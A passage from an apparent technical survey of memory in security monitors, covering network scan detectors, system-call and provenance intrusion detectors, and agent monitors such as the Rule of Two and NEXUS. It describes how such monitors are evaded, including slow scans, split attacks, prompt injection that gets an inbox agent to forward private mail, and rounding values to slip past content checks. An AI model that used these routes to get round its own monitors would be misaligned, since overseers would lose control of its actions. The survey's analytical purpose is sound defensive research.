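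Dreger and colleagues then had Bro delete connections after 30 minutes without activity. This stopped the growth in connection records, but the scan detector's table of address pairs kept growing and filled the memory after just over four days. They fixed this by deleting each pair 15 minutes after its last use. Whenever Bro deleted a pair, it also had to lower that source's count to keep the table of counts consistent with the table of pairs.

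The second timeout in effect restores the old rule of N destinations within T seconds. With a threshold of 20 addresses, a scanner that tries one new address a minute never has more than about 15 in the table, so Bro never flags it. An attacker can also exploit the first timeout by sending half of an attack, waiting until Bro has deleted the connection, and then sending the rest. Dreger and colleagues recommend that each site choose its own timeouts so that attackers cannot predict them.

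Bro could also save memory, with little loss of information, by storing each connection attempt in 36 bytes and creating a full record only if a reply came. Between a fifth and a quarter of connections were attempts that nobody answered. The change reduced the memory used for connections by 51% on a two-hour recording and 36% on the six-day one. It altered Bro's description of about 2% of connections in the shorter recording, and nearly all of those had failed in some way.

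### Tables that cannot grow

*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes a detector with a fixed amount of memory, simple enough to build into network hardware, where it could cut off infected machines before a worm spread. It replaces the ratio with a count of failures minus successes. Each connection attempt from outside counts as a failure at first and adds 1 to the source's count. A reply subtracts 2, which cancels the failure and records a success. The device blocks new connections from a source whose count reaches a threshold, such as 5 for scans from the internet.

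The whole state takes 5 MB. A 4 MB table holds the counts for up to a million addresses. A 1 MB table has a million one-byte entries, each recording which sides of a connection have sent packets and how long ago. A formula assigns each connection to an entry, and two connections can be assigned to the same one. The device then treats them as one connection, so a new scan attempt may look like part of an established connection and add nothing to the count.

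In a 72-minute test on Berkeley traffic, the device flagged over 470 outside addresses. Weaver and colleagues checked several dozen of these by hand and found one false alarm. The connection table became about 20% full, so the device missed about 20% of scan attempts. At that rate, a scanner whose attempts all fail would need just over six tries on average, instead of five, to reach the threshold. With a 4 MB table, the device would miss slightly more than 5% of attempts.

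When the address table is full, the device deletes the entry with the lowest count, since that source is the least likely to be a scanner. Deleting the oldest entry could discard a slow scanner that was close to the threshold. Weaver and colleagues accept missed attempts to avoid false alarms, because the device blocks machines automatically. Schneider favored false alarms over misses, but he was analyzing rules that a program must never break. A scan detector can miss one attempt and still catch the next.

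Subtracting successes from the count also lets attackers offset failed probes with successes they create themselves. An attacker who controls a machine on each side of the device can open connections between them on many ports, the numbered channels that separate a machine's services. Each connection counts as a success and cancels one failed probe. If the device ignores port numbers, each pair of machines counts as only one success, but the device can no longer detect a scan of many ports on a single machine. The device also keeps counts from falling below −20, which limits how many failed probes a source can offset in advance.

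Finally, the device lowers every positive count by one each minute, much as some agent monitors let a risk score decay. This keeps occasional failures from adding up, but also lets a worm scan up to about one address a minute indefinitely. Weaver and colleagues consider a network of 65,536 addresses with 256 vulnerable machines, and a worm that aims half its scans inside the network. Each infected machine then needs about 512 scans to find another victim. At one scan a second, the limit in an earlier design, infections double every eight and a half minutes. At one scan a minute, they double every eight and a half hours, which gives people time to notice and respond.

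## Watching hosts: from system-call windows to provenance graphs

A port scan is visible from the network, but once an attacker is inside a computer, most of the evidence lies in what programs do there. Host monitors record system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system's kernel, such as to open a file, start another program or send data. Since the 1990s, researchers have moved from monitors that store the last few calls to monitors that store a graph of everything that happened on a machine. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the larger memory improves detection less than its designers reported.

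### A memory of a few calls

A program makes its system calls at fixed places in its code, so short sequences of calls recur even when no two complete runs are alike. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used this regularity to detect intrusions without a description of any attack. They recorded a program during harmless work and stored which calls followed which within a short window. Suppose the harmless recording is

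open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close,

where "mmap" maps a file into memory and "getrlimit" looks up a limit on resources. With a window of four calls, the monitor stores what came one, two and three steps after each call.

| Call | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
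| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now the program runs again, and its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". Four pairs in the new run are missing from the table: "open" three steps after "open", "open" two steps after "read", "open" directly after "open", and "getrlimit" two steps after "open". If the monitor looks k steps ahead, a run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With k = 3 and L = 8, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%.

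The table stays fixed once the monitor is in use. The session state is only the last three calls and the number of mismatches so far.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a mail program that attackers often targeted. They sent 112 varied test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the table needed only about 1,500 entries, and in one run almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% when compared with sendmail's table.

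Attacks stood out less clearly. With the same window, one attack that gave a user full control of the machine produced 4.1% mismatches, and four runs of another produced between 1.5% and 4.2%. An attack through an old mail alias produced only 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two mail accounts kept forwarding a message to each other, produced 1.8%. No single threshold on the mismatch rate would flag all the attacks without also flagging the fault. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use, so the study gives no false positive rate.

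The method also ignores the arguments of each call, so it would not distinguish sessions A and B in the first section, in which an agent emails either payroll data or a price list. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, because the programs would then behave normally.

Later versions stored whole sequences instead of pairs. Both methods accept every sequence seen in training, but the pair method also accepts new sequences made up of familiar pairs. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that the pair method gave significantly fewer false positives than the whole-sequence method on the data sets researchers had used for years.

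### How long the window has to be

The whole-sequence detector, stide, seemed to need a window of at least six system calls, and for years nobody could explain why. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) traced this minimum to a property of the attack data.

Suppose a program's harmless runs include "fork, read, close, delete" and "open, read, close, exit", but never "open, read, close, delete". With a window of three calls, the detector would miss this last sequence, because "open, read, close" and "read, close, delete" both occur in harmless runs. With a window of four, it would catch it. Tan and Maxion call this a minimal foreign sequence, meaning one that never occurred in training although all its shorter parts did. Stide can detect such a sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence.

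They confirmed this by inserting minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into artificial data and trying every window length from 2 to 15. Stide found a sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence, and then it always did. A second detector, which estimated the probability of each symbol from the preceding ones, also found sequences longer than its window. The inserted sequences were made of pieces that were rare in training, which favors a detector that uses frequencies. Stide ignores frequencies, so it treats a pair that occurred once in a million calls the same as one that occurred constantly.

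In the original sendmail data, one recording of the mail-alias attack contained a single minimal foreign sequence, six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. Every other attack recording that Tan and Maxion list contained an unfamiliar pair, so a window of two would have been enough to detect those. The number six therefore came from one sequence in one recording, and Tan and Maxion add that even this sequence might reflect too little training data rather than the attack. A designer can't work out the right length beforehand, because unfamiliar sequences are by definition absent from the harmless data.

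Tan and Maxion conclude that the only drawback of too long a window is extra computing time. However, any window that contains an unfamiliar sequence is itself unfamiliar, so lengthening the window can add alarms but never remove one. If the training data are sparse, some of the added alarms will be false. Their artificial test data contained no unfamiliar harmless sequences, so the experiment could not have shown these false alarms.

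Like the bounded-history monitors of the second section, stide treats two histories alike if they end in the same calls. Tan and Maxion's early results also indicated that attackers can deliberately evade such detectors.

### From sequences to graphs

If an intruder reads a password file on Monday and sends it out on Friday, no practical window of system calls covers both events. Whole-system provenance connects them by building a graph whose nodes are processes (running programs), files and sockets (endpoints of network connections). Each system call adds an edge in the direction that data or control could flow. Reading a file adds an edge from the file to the process, writing adds one from the process to the file, and starting a program adds one from parent to child. A path from one node to another means that the first could have influenced the second, however much time passed between the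 events.

The position paper *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection (2018)* called provenance the ideal data for detecting intrusions and described analysis of the provenance graph as the ultimate means toward complete security coverage.

The record's accuracy depends on how its events are captured. Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020) point out in *UNICORN* that a monitor that intercepts system calls may log different arguments from those the kernel finally uses, because a program can change them after the monitor reads them. They therefore worked mainly with CamFlow, a recorder that hooks into the kernel at the points where the kernel controls access to data.

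### HOLMES: matching paths to the stages of an attack

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector for intrusions that unfold over weeks or months, which security firms call advanced persistent threats. One firm, Mandiant, estimated that malware stayed an average of 365 days in the organizations it studied. Milajerdi and colleagues surveyed about 300 reports of such attacks and found that the attackers used different techniques but went through mostly the same stages. An intruder breaks in, establishes a foothold, gains more rights, explores, moves to other machines, steals or destroys something, and cleans up.

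HOLMES uses rules written by experts to match events to these stages. Most rules concern a single event and set conditions on what came before it. For example, running a command-line tool matches the foothold stage only if the process depends on another process that HOLMES has already matched to a break-in.

When HOLMES matches a step, it tags the processes, files and sockets involved with a pointer and copies the pointer along each later edge, as in taint tracking. To check a rule, it reads only the pointers on the items in the current event, because searching backward through millions of events for each condition would be too slow. Many items carry the same pointers, so they share one stored list.

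The matched steps and the flows between them form a second, much smaller graph that an analyst can read. HOLMES then computes a score from the most severe step found at each stage. The table shows one attack from the tests, in which a user's browser downloaded a malicious file.

| Stage | What HOLMES found | Severity | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break-in | The machine ran the downloaded file | Critical | 10 | 1.1 |
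| 2. Foothold | The file's process opened a command line | Medium | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3. More rights | Nothing | | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4. Exploration | It ran commands such as "whoami" | High | 8 | 1.4 |
| 5. Other machines | Nothing | | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6. Theft or damage | It sent data to the attacker | High | 8 | 1.6 |
| 7. Cleanup | It deleted the downloaded file | Medium | 6 | 1.7 |

The score is the product of the values, each raised to the power of its weight:

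10^1.1 × 6^1.2 × 8^1.4 × 8^1.6 × 6^1.7 ≈ 1,163,881.

Because the values multiply, a connected chain scores far higher than one alarming step. The break-in alone would score about 13. Reading data from an unfamiliar address, which harmless programs do all the time, scores 2.1.

Harmless programs also match more serious rules. For example, the web server nginx reads the password file when it starts. HOLMES learned from four days of harmless activity to ignore such matches, but it also stored how many bytes had moved. If nginx later reads much more from the password file than it did in training, the match counts again.

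Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on 20 days of logs from seven computers, recorded for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nine attacks by professional testers made up less than 0.001% of the data. The highest score for harmless activity was 338 and the lowest for an attack was 608, so any threshold between those scores separates the two perfectly. This result is less impressive than it looks because the team could see the gap before choosing a threshold.

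A two-week live test is better evidence, because the team fixed all settings beforehand and didn't know what attacks to expect. The team observed no missed attacks. Some false alarms came from administrators who logged in from unfamiliar addresses, since HOLMES added up the severity of everything they then did. Another two weeks of harmless activity produced no false alarms. However, the live threshold was 1,378, so the attack that had scored 608, which the testers broke off before doing any damage, would have stayed below it.

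HOLMES processed the logs as fast as they arrived, and Milajerdi and colleagues estimate that one processor could handle hundreds of computers. HOLMES's memory use grew almost in proportion to the number of events.

### UNICORN: a sketch of fixed size

HOLMES depends on experts who know how attacks proceed. UNICORN instead learns what a computer's graph normally looks like and flags departures from it. Because these graphs grow for as long as the computer runs, Han and colleagues had to find a way to compare them without holding them in memory.

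UNICORN first gives each node a label for its type, such as "file". In each round that follows, it extends the node's label with the labels of the edges and nodes leading into that node. After one round the label might mean "file written by a process", and after two, "file written by a process that read from a socket". Han and colleagues normally used three rounds. UNICORN then counts how many nodes carry each label.

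The counts decay by a factor of e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the number of edges that have arrived since. Unlike the fixed timeouts in Bro, this doesn't always erase an old event. An event just upstream of something the machine is doing now is part of the new node's label and counts in full. In tests, a slow decay worked best, while never forgetting and forgetting at once both worked badly.

Finally, UNICORN turns the counts into a sketch, a list of 2,000 entries that stays the same length however large the graph becomes. It chooses the entries by a form of random sampling, so that the share of positions at which two sketches agree estimates how similar the two sets of counts are:

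similarity = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of nodes with label i. If half the nodes in one graph have label 1 and half have label 2, while the other graph has shares of 50%, 25% and 25% for labels 1, 2 and 3, the similarity is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

During training, UNICORN makes a sketch every few thousand edges and groups similar ones into phases, such as startup and normal service. It later raises an alarm if a new sketch fits neither the current phase nor a permitted next one. The model doesn't change after training, so an attacker can't gradually train it to accept an intrusion. However, any new but harmless activity will also set off an alarm until someone retrains the model.

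The table gives results for recordings from three DARPA systems and from two attacks that Han and colleagues staged on a server that builds software.

| Data set | Harmless recordings | Attacks detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA CADETS | 66 | 100% | 98% |
| DARPA ClearScope | 43 | 100% | 98% |
| DARPA THEIA | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Staged attack 1 | 125 | 96% | 85% |
| Staged attack 2 | 125 | 80% | 75% |

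The DARPA rows are weak evidence about false alarms, because Han and colleagues used nine tenths of the harmless recordings for training. The staged attacks are a harder test, since the team designed the harmless and harmful recordings to resemble each other, much like benign twins. Each round of testing used 25 harmless and 25 harmful recordings, so the percentages imply that UNICORN flagged about one in six harmless recordings in the first case and one in four in the second.

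In another experiment, on 125 recordings of ordinary browsing and similar tasks, UNICORN raised 96 false alarms when it looked one step upstream and two when it looked three steps upstream. Looking further didn't always help, because irrelevant context can hide an attack.

UNICORN used at most 687 MB of memory in its standard setting, and about 12% of one processor. The tradeoff is that nobody can identify an attack by reading 2,000 sampled numbers, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause of an alarm requires separate tools.

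### Dependence explosion

Many edges in a provenance graph don't reflect any real influence. Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests in sequence, reading one input and writing one output for each. A monitor that records only system calls can't determine which input the server used for which output, so each output appears to depend on every input so far. The graph then has 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 possible links, of which only 1,000 are real. Researchers call this dependence explosion. Taint that follows all these links soon covers most of the machine. An AI agent that rereads its whole context at every step can produce the same effect.

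Milajerdi and colleagues give an example from one of the DARPA attacks. An intruder controls nginx, which writes to an error log, and later an unrelated program, cat, displays the log. The graph connects cat to the intruder, although the intruder does not control cat.

HOLMES ranks such links by how many separate programs an attacker would have to take over to control the whole path. If nginx starts another program, the number is one, because control passes from parent to child. For the path from nginx through the log to cat, the number is two, since the attacker would also need a flaw in cat. HOLMES ignores paths above a chosen limit, which removes long chains of coincidence but leaves many short ones. In the tests the limit was three, so the path to cat would still have counted.

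Other systems, such as BEEP and ProTracer, address the cause by dividing a long-lived process into smaller units of work. If each request in the example above is its own unit, the 500,500 possible links shrink to the 1,000 real ones. Finding the boundaries between units requires training runs and changes to the program's code, which HOLMES avoids.

### What a monitor can leave out of the log

Storage is the other reason to shrink these graphs. Han and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 TB of logs containing about 2 billion records, or about 750 bytes each. Milajerdi and colleagues say a single computer produces tens of millions of events a day. At 750 bytes per event, 20 million events would add 15 GB to the raw log each day.

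HOLMES stores its graph in less than 5 bytes per event, so the same computer would add under 100 MB a day. Part of the saving comes from leaving out events that don't change any dependencies. If a process reads the same unchanged file fifty times, only the first read adds a dependency. An investigator tracing an attack would reach the same conclusions from the shorter log, but a rule that counts reads would give a different result, so HOLMES has to track the number of bytes separately.

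| Reduced record | Size | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES's compact graph | Under 5 bytes per event | Which items could have influenced which | Repeated events that add no dependency |
| HOLMES's stage graph | 1,875 times fewer edges than the full graph | Suspicious steps and the flows between them | Everything that no rule matched |
| UNICORN's sketch | 2,000 entries, whatever the size of the graph | Approximate similarity to normal behavior | Which events occurred |

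Even the compact graph eventually fills the memory. The machine that ran HOLMES had 150 GB, enough to hold the graphs of 100 such computers for about 15 days. That is far less than the year that Mandiant's intruders typically stayed. In principle, HOLMES could delete old edges and keep the labels its rules need. It would still detect the later stages of an attack, but an analyst could no longer trace the attack back to the break-in.

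### Simple models catch up

After UNICORN, most new detectors used neural networks to learn normal graphs, and many reported near-perfect results. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading systems in a common framework and concluded that none was fit for practical use. A simple neural network matched the best of them on five of seven DARPA data sets, and ran faster with fewer resources.

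*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) explains how this network, Velox, works. For each event, Velox takes the text that identifies the two items involved, such as a file path, a command line or a network address, and predicts which system call connects them. If the prediction is poor, Velox treats the event as suspicious. It learns from past activity during training, but in use it judges each event on its own, so it belongs in the same row as monitors that keep no session state.

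The two researchers also describe how earlier studies inflated their results. One common method labeled every node within two steps of a malicious one as malicious, so a detector got credit for flagging harmless files nearby. Earlier studies counted thousands of malicious nodes in the DARPA data, but when the team checked the recordings by hand, it found between 41 and 123 per data set.

The comparisons were also flawed. Researchers had tuned their own systems carefully but not the rival ones. Some had trained part of their detector on the test data. Most papers didn't report that results varied greatly between runs with identical settings. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) adds that studies prepared and divided the same data differently, so their published scores can't be compared fairly.

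*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler method, which flags any program name or path not seen in training. The test was stricter because it excluded known recording errors from four DARPA data sets and set every threshold without using the test period. On key measures of alarm quality at a fixed threshold, the method matched or beat the learned detectors selected for comparison.

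A list of names contains no information about order or flow, so these results raise the question of whether the graphs were worth building. But the test data may also explain the results. Bilot and Pasquier cite research showing that the DARPA recordings contain artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks. The malicious download in the HOLMES example ran under a name that had probably never appeared on that computer before, which a detector can flag without any history. Guerra and colleagues' graph model, Theseus, clearly outperformed the other learned systems only on the Theia data, which describes programs and files most fully. The DARPA tests therefore can't show how much a graph helps against an attack in which every step looks ordinary.

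Learned detectors do worse on real companies' data. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on logs from users of two commercial security services, covering about 5,000 Windows and 10,000 Linux machines. The detectors' average AUC was 61% on a real cryptocurrency-mining attack and 57% on a real information-stealing attack. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Training on one computer and testing on another lowered AUC by 27% on average.

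False alarms arose mainly because people keep doing new things. In one of the DARPA collections, less than 20% of the log entries were unfamiliar for over 96% of processes. On a real computer, that was true of only about 65% of processes, and about a fifth were entirely unfamiliar. Where harmless activity changed often, three of the five detectors had false positive rates above 23%. Xiao and colleagues' remedy reduced the rate from about 25% to about 10%, which is still far too high for a monitor that blocks actions automatically. They also note that intruders may already be present when training begins, so the detector would learn to treat the attack as normal. HOLMES and UNICORN both assume that the system is free of intruders at the start.

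A correct alarm may still be of little use to an investigator. Guerra and colleagues found that several systems detected an attack without identifying enough of the processes involved to reconstruct it. Orthrus, a detector that Bilot and Pasquier helped develop, first flags a few suspicious nodes and then follows the graph from them to recover more of the attack, which a list of names wouldn't allow. It still needs good starting points. In a test attack that Xiao and colleagues staged on a Windows machine, Orthrus flagged only one of 44 malicious items, along with about three of 23,573 harmless ones. The most sensitive detector flagged 42 of the 44, but also 2,821 harmless items that an analyst would have to rule out.

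## Flags, sets and counters: the Rule of Two and NEXUS

Provenance graphs can fill a large machine's memory, but an agent monitor can catch some multi-step attacks with three bits. The rule it would enforce comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which offers design advice to developers. It concerns three things an agent may be able to do:

- process untrusted input, such as email from strangers;
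- access private data or sensitive systems;
- change something or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of these. If a task requires all three, the agent should either start a new session with an empty context window (the text the model can see) or work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

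Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam message tells it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker, which takes all three abilities. The developer can prevent the attack by removing any one ability. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment without real data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

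### The rule as three bits

In this form, the rule limits what an agent is able to do, so a developer can check it before the session starts and the monitor needs no memory. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested fixed limits by allowing each agent only the tools its job required. seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically proved security properties, refused all other calls. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks. However, the developer has to know in advance what each agent will need, and fixed limits can't prevent misuse of a tool the job requires.

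A monitor can apply the rule more flexibly by recording which of the three things the agent has actually done. It keeps one bit for each, all initially 0, and updates them with every action:

new bits = old bits OR bits for this action.

If an action would leave all three bits set, the monitor blocks it or asks the user. The other seven combinations are legal, and each permits a different set of continuations, so this version of the rule needs all three bits.

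The monitor also blocks some work that can't leak anything. If an agent fills in a web form, reads the page that comes back, and then tries to open an internal file, the monitor stops it because all three bits would be on. But no private data has left, and none can leave if the agent sends nothing more. Meta allows this order as long as the agent loses its ability to communicate when it moves to internal data.

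A monitor needs only two bits to apply the Rule of Two, one for "has read untrusted content" and one for "has accessed private data". It blocks outgoing messages and state changes only once both bits are on. It has to update the bits for the proposed action before deciding whether to block it, since a single action, such as a bank transfer, can both access a sensitive system and change it.

Even this version blocks a lot of harmless work. Most web pages contain no hidden instructions, but reading any of them turns on the first bit. The bits also stay on, so in a long session the agent may eventually need approval for every email. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, which searches the web and has the user's private details, must ask the user before every reservation or deposit.

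The monitor can safely clear the bits only if the agent's context is cleared too, because otherwise the agent can still use the private data or follow the planted instruction. This is why Meta requires a fresh context window for a new session. Notes that the agent saves can still carry the data or the instruction into the next session.

The rule doesn't cover harm that involves no untrusted input, as when the agent in the first section searched for other credentials after a login error. Meta lists agents' own mistakes among the risks the rule doesn't address.

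### Flags for a team of agents

If a monitor keeps separate bits for each agent, an attack can pass from one agent to another. In Alhindi's example of an accounts team, one agent reads suppliers' emails but can't make payments, and another makes payments but can't read the emails. Hidden instructions in an email can travel between them because each handoff is allowed. The team can therefore have all three of Meta's properties even if no single agent does. To address this, a monitor can keep one set of bits for the whole team, or copy the bits at each handoff, as BPFence does when a process starts a child.

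*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps one record for a whole chain of agents. The record is the set of action types used so far. The designer lists combinations that must not occur in one session, such as reading confidential documents and sending external messages. When one agent delegates to another, the monitor merges their lists, so the second agent can't drop a restriction.

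Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test didn't depend on the model falling for an attack. In AgentDojo's four domains, the success rate of data-theft attacks fell from 75–100% to zero. Banning combinations doesn't help when a single action does the damage, so the system also compares each action with the user's declared task. That check reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%. With the system, task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. These drops come from all six of its checks together, so we can't tell from them how much the set of action types contributes on its own.

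### The four fields of NEXUS

NEXUS, the monitor by Hossain and colleagues, keeps counters as well as sets. In each turn, the agent submits a plan that lists its tool calls in order, with their arguments, the permissions they need and their estimated cost. NEXUS checks the plan against nine fixed rules and searches the arguments for things like passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses. A small statistical model also gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1.

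NEXUS then allows the plan, blocks it, prompts the user to confirm it, or returns it to the agent for revision. It always blocks a plan with two critical violations. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise prompts the user to confirm it.

All of these checks concern the current plan. NEXUS also keeps four fields to account for earlier turns, and their values can trigger a request for confirmation.

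| Field | Update | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed entities | Add each sensitive item that the session exposes | Ask the user if the set has any entry and the plan sends data out |
| Permissions | Add the permissions used | Notice access that builds up over several turns |
| Unsafe attempts | Add 1 for each repeated unsafe attempt | Ask the user about later actions, even ones that would normally pass |
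| Cost | Add the plan's estimated cost | Notice spending that builds up over several turns |

Hossain and colleagues illustrate the rules for exposed entities and unsafe attempts with example sessions. They describe permissions and cost only as running totals, without giving the thresholds at which NEXUS responds.

In the cross-step exfiltration example, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarizes it in the next turn, and then sends the contents to an outside address. The third turn is an ordinary network request on its own, so NEXUS allows it without session memory. With session memory, NEXUS has the file in its set of exposed entities and prompts the user.

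NEXUS's rule only checks whether the set is empty, so a single bit would lead to the same decision. Storing the item names still makes the decision easier to understand, because NEXUS can show the user which file the agent has read. The rule also doesn't depend on whether the agent has read anything untrusted. If a user asks an agent to send the payroll file to the company's accountant, NEXUS will require confirmation, although the Rule of Two would let the agent proceed.

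In the example of repeated intent, an agent submits the same file deletion three times, and NEXUS blocks it each time. In the fourth turn, the agent tries to read a file at a sensitive path. NEXUS would normally allow this, but it asks the user because the counter is now at 3. An agent that had run into the same mistaken block three times would also bring the counter to 3, and NEXUS would ask the user about its next read too.

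*LivePI* (2026) describes a monitor that uses such a counter more strictly. Once it has blocked too many calls in a session, it automatically blocks all later ones. NEXUS asks the user instead, which does less harm when the count is wrong but gives a persistent attacker another chance to get approval.

The fields take little space because the sets grow only when something new appears and the two totals are single numbers. NEXUS took a median of 0.2 milliseconds to check a plan on one processor core, but Hossain and colleagues measured this on separate plans rather than long sessions.

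### The test on 120 sessions

Hossain and colleagues tested the four fields on 120 sessions they wrote themselves. Each of the 95 attack sessions has a critical turn, at which the session as a whole becomes unsafe. The other 25 sessions are harmless controls.

| Type of session | Sessions | Flagged without session memory | Flagged with session memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-step exfiltration | 35 | 0 | 35 |
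| Escalating privilege | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Incremental sensitive access | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Repeated unsafe intent | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless controls | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for attacks follow from the test's design. The critical turn in each attack looks acceptable when judged alone, so a monitor without session memory could not have caught it.

The perfect score with memory is also less informative than it looks, because the attacks closely match the fields. The exfiltration sessions expose a file and then send data out, which is the sequence the exposed-entity rule detects. The repeated-intent sessions have three blocked deletions followed by a read, which is the pattern the counter detects. In the escalating-privilege sessions, NEXUS blocks a deletion because the agent lacks permission, and the agent retries with a plan that costs more than one and a half times as much. Hossain and colleagues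 designed a check for that jump in cost.

The sessions also repeat one another. All 35 exfiltration sessions begin by loading one of six files, and the 20 repeated-intent sessions begin by trying to delete one of six other files. Hossain and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 96.1% to 100% for the detection rate, but this assumes the 95 attacks are independent. Since they come from four templates, the result is closer to four successful checks that the code works as intended, and it provides little evidence about attacks that someone else might devise.

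The controls are the weakest part of the test. Even if the 25 control sessions are typical of harmless work, the absence of false alarms is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 13.6%, according to the paper's interval. The controls also can't have included a session like B. The exfiltration rule triggers a prompt to the user whenever a plan sends data after the session has exposed something sensitive. As described, the rule would have flagged any control that read a sensitive file and then sent out something harmless, but NEXUS flagged none. A test with matched benign twins would have included such sessions.

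Another test by Hossain and colleagues has a similar weakness. They paired 100 prompt-injection attacks, written in five styles, with 100 harmless controls, and NEXUS flagged every attack and no controls. But they made the controls by leaving out the unsafe step, so a monitor could tell the two groups apart by checking for that step. The fixed rules alone achieved the same score.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They regard results on their own templates as upper bounds, and they have not tested the session fields on recordings of agents doing real work. NEXUS also supports only seven tools so far.

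### When harmful and harmless work use the same tools

NEXUS did much worse on AgentHarm, a public benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.508, and its recall, the share of attacks caught, was 0.705, so it flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and about 120 of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect monitor, was 0.591. A monitor that flagged every task would have scored higher, at 0.667.

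This is because many of AgentHarm's harmful and harmless tasks use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues gave NEXUS the list of tools for each task but left out the user's request, which often contained the only sign of harm. They consider this a limit of any monitor that checks only the structure of a plan. A session memory that records only which tools an agent has used would have the same limit.

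NEXUS also raised more false alarms when the test plans no longer resembled its rules. On the team's template-based benchmark, it flagged one of 25 safe plans. The team then wrote 200 plans without reusing the vocabulary of the rules, and NEXUS flagged 16 of the 35 safe ones. It also flagged 13 of 20 safe plans designed to look suspicious. NEXUS judged each plan separately in these tests, so the results measure only the fixed rules and the risk score. They do suggest that the session fields might also do worse on sessions written by someone else.

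### Sessions A and B

In each system, sessions A and B from the first section produce the same memory, although the agent emails payroll data in one and a price list in the other.

| Step in session A or B | Bits (untrusted, private, outgoing) | Exposed entities in NEXUS |
|---|---|---|
| Read the web page | 1, 0, 0 | None |
| Read the payroll file | 1, 1, 0 | Payroll file |
| Propose the email | Would become 1, 1, 1: ask the user | Payroll file, and the plan sends data: ask the user |

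A rule that uses only these fields and the action type cannot distinguish between the two emails. Muruaga's set of action types has the same problem, and Muruaga leaves detailed checking of arguments to other tools.

NEXUS checks arguments, so it might recognize a field such as "salary" in the body of the first email and respond more severely. But it may miss an unlabeled column of figures. Even when the check works, it doesn't help session B, because the exposed-entity rule still makes NEXUS ask the user about the price list. A list of trusted recipients can't distinguish the two sessions either, because both emails go to the same address.

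Asking the user is less disruptive than blocking, since session B can continue after one approval. But the user then has to notice the difference that the monitor's memory doesn't record. Most of Anthropic's testers missed even clearly dangerous commands, and Meta warns that users may confirm warnings without reading them. The more harmless emails the monitor asks about, the less likely users are to examine a harmful one.

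Harmless software often reads a secret and sends data over the network. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, which are packages of instructions and code for research agents. A security scan of the library produced 34 critical findings, 28 of them from rules that flag any package that makes a network call and reads an environment variable, a setting that often holds an access key. The library's maintainers describe this pattern as a systematic false positive, because a skill may read its own key to call its own service. The scan examined code rather than live sessions, but its rules have the same form as a ban on reading a secret and then sending data.

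A monitor can distinguish session A from session B by storing the sensitive values themselves, as Chen and colleagues' monitor does. Their monitor also records each value's source and type, so its rules can depend on where a value came from as well as where it is going.

Matching content also causes false alarms. *AGATE* (2026) tested such a check on 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and it refused at least one action in six of them. Of the eight refusals, five came from legitimate reuse of content, two from false matches on file names, and one from a correct match with a configured rule about where data could go. The refusals did not necessarily make the tasks fail. The check can also miss attacks. In another *AGATE* test case, rewriting the content broke the match but left the intended operation intact. Similarly, an agent might get past a check for exact values by rounding every salary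 before sending it.

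## A decaying risk score: Session Risk Memory

The counter of unsafe attempts in NEXUS only goes up, so three mistaken blocks at the start of a session still count against the agent hours later. A decaying risk score gives old evidence less weight over time. *Session Risk Memory (SRM)* (Chitan, 2026) adds such a score to ILION, a monitor that evaluates each action separately.

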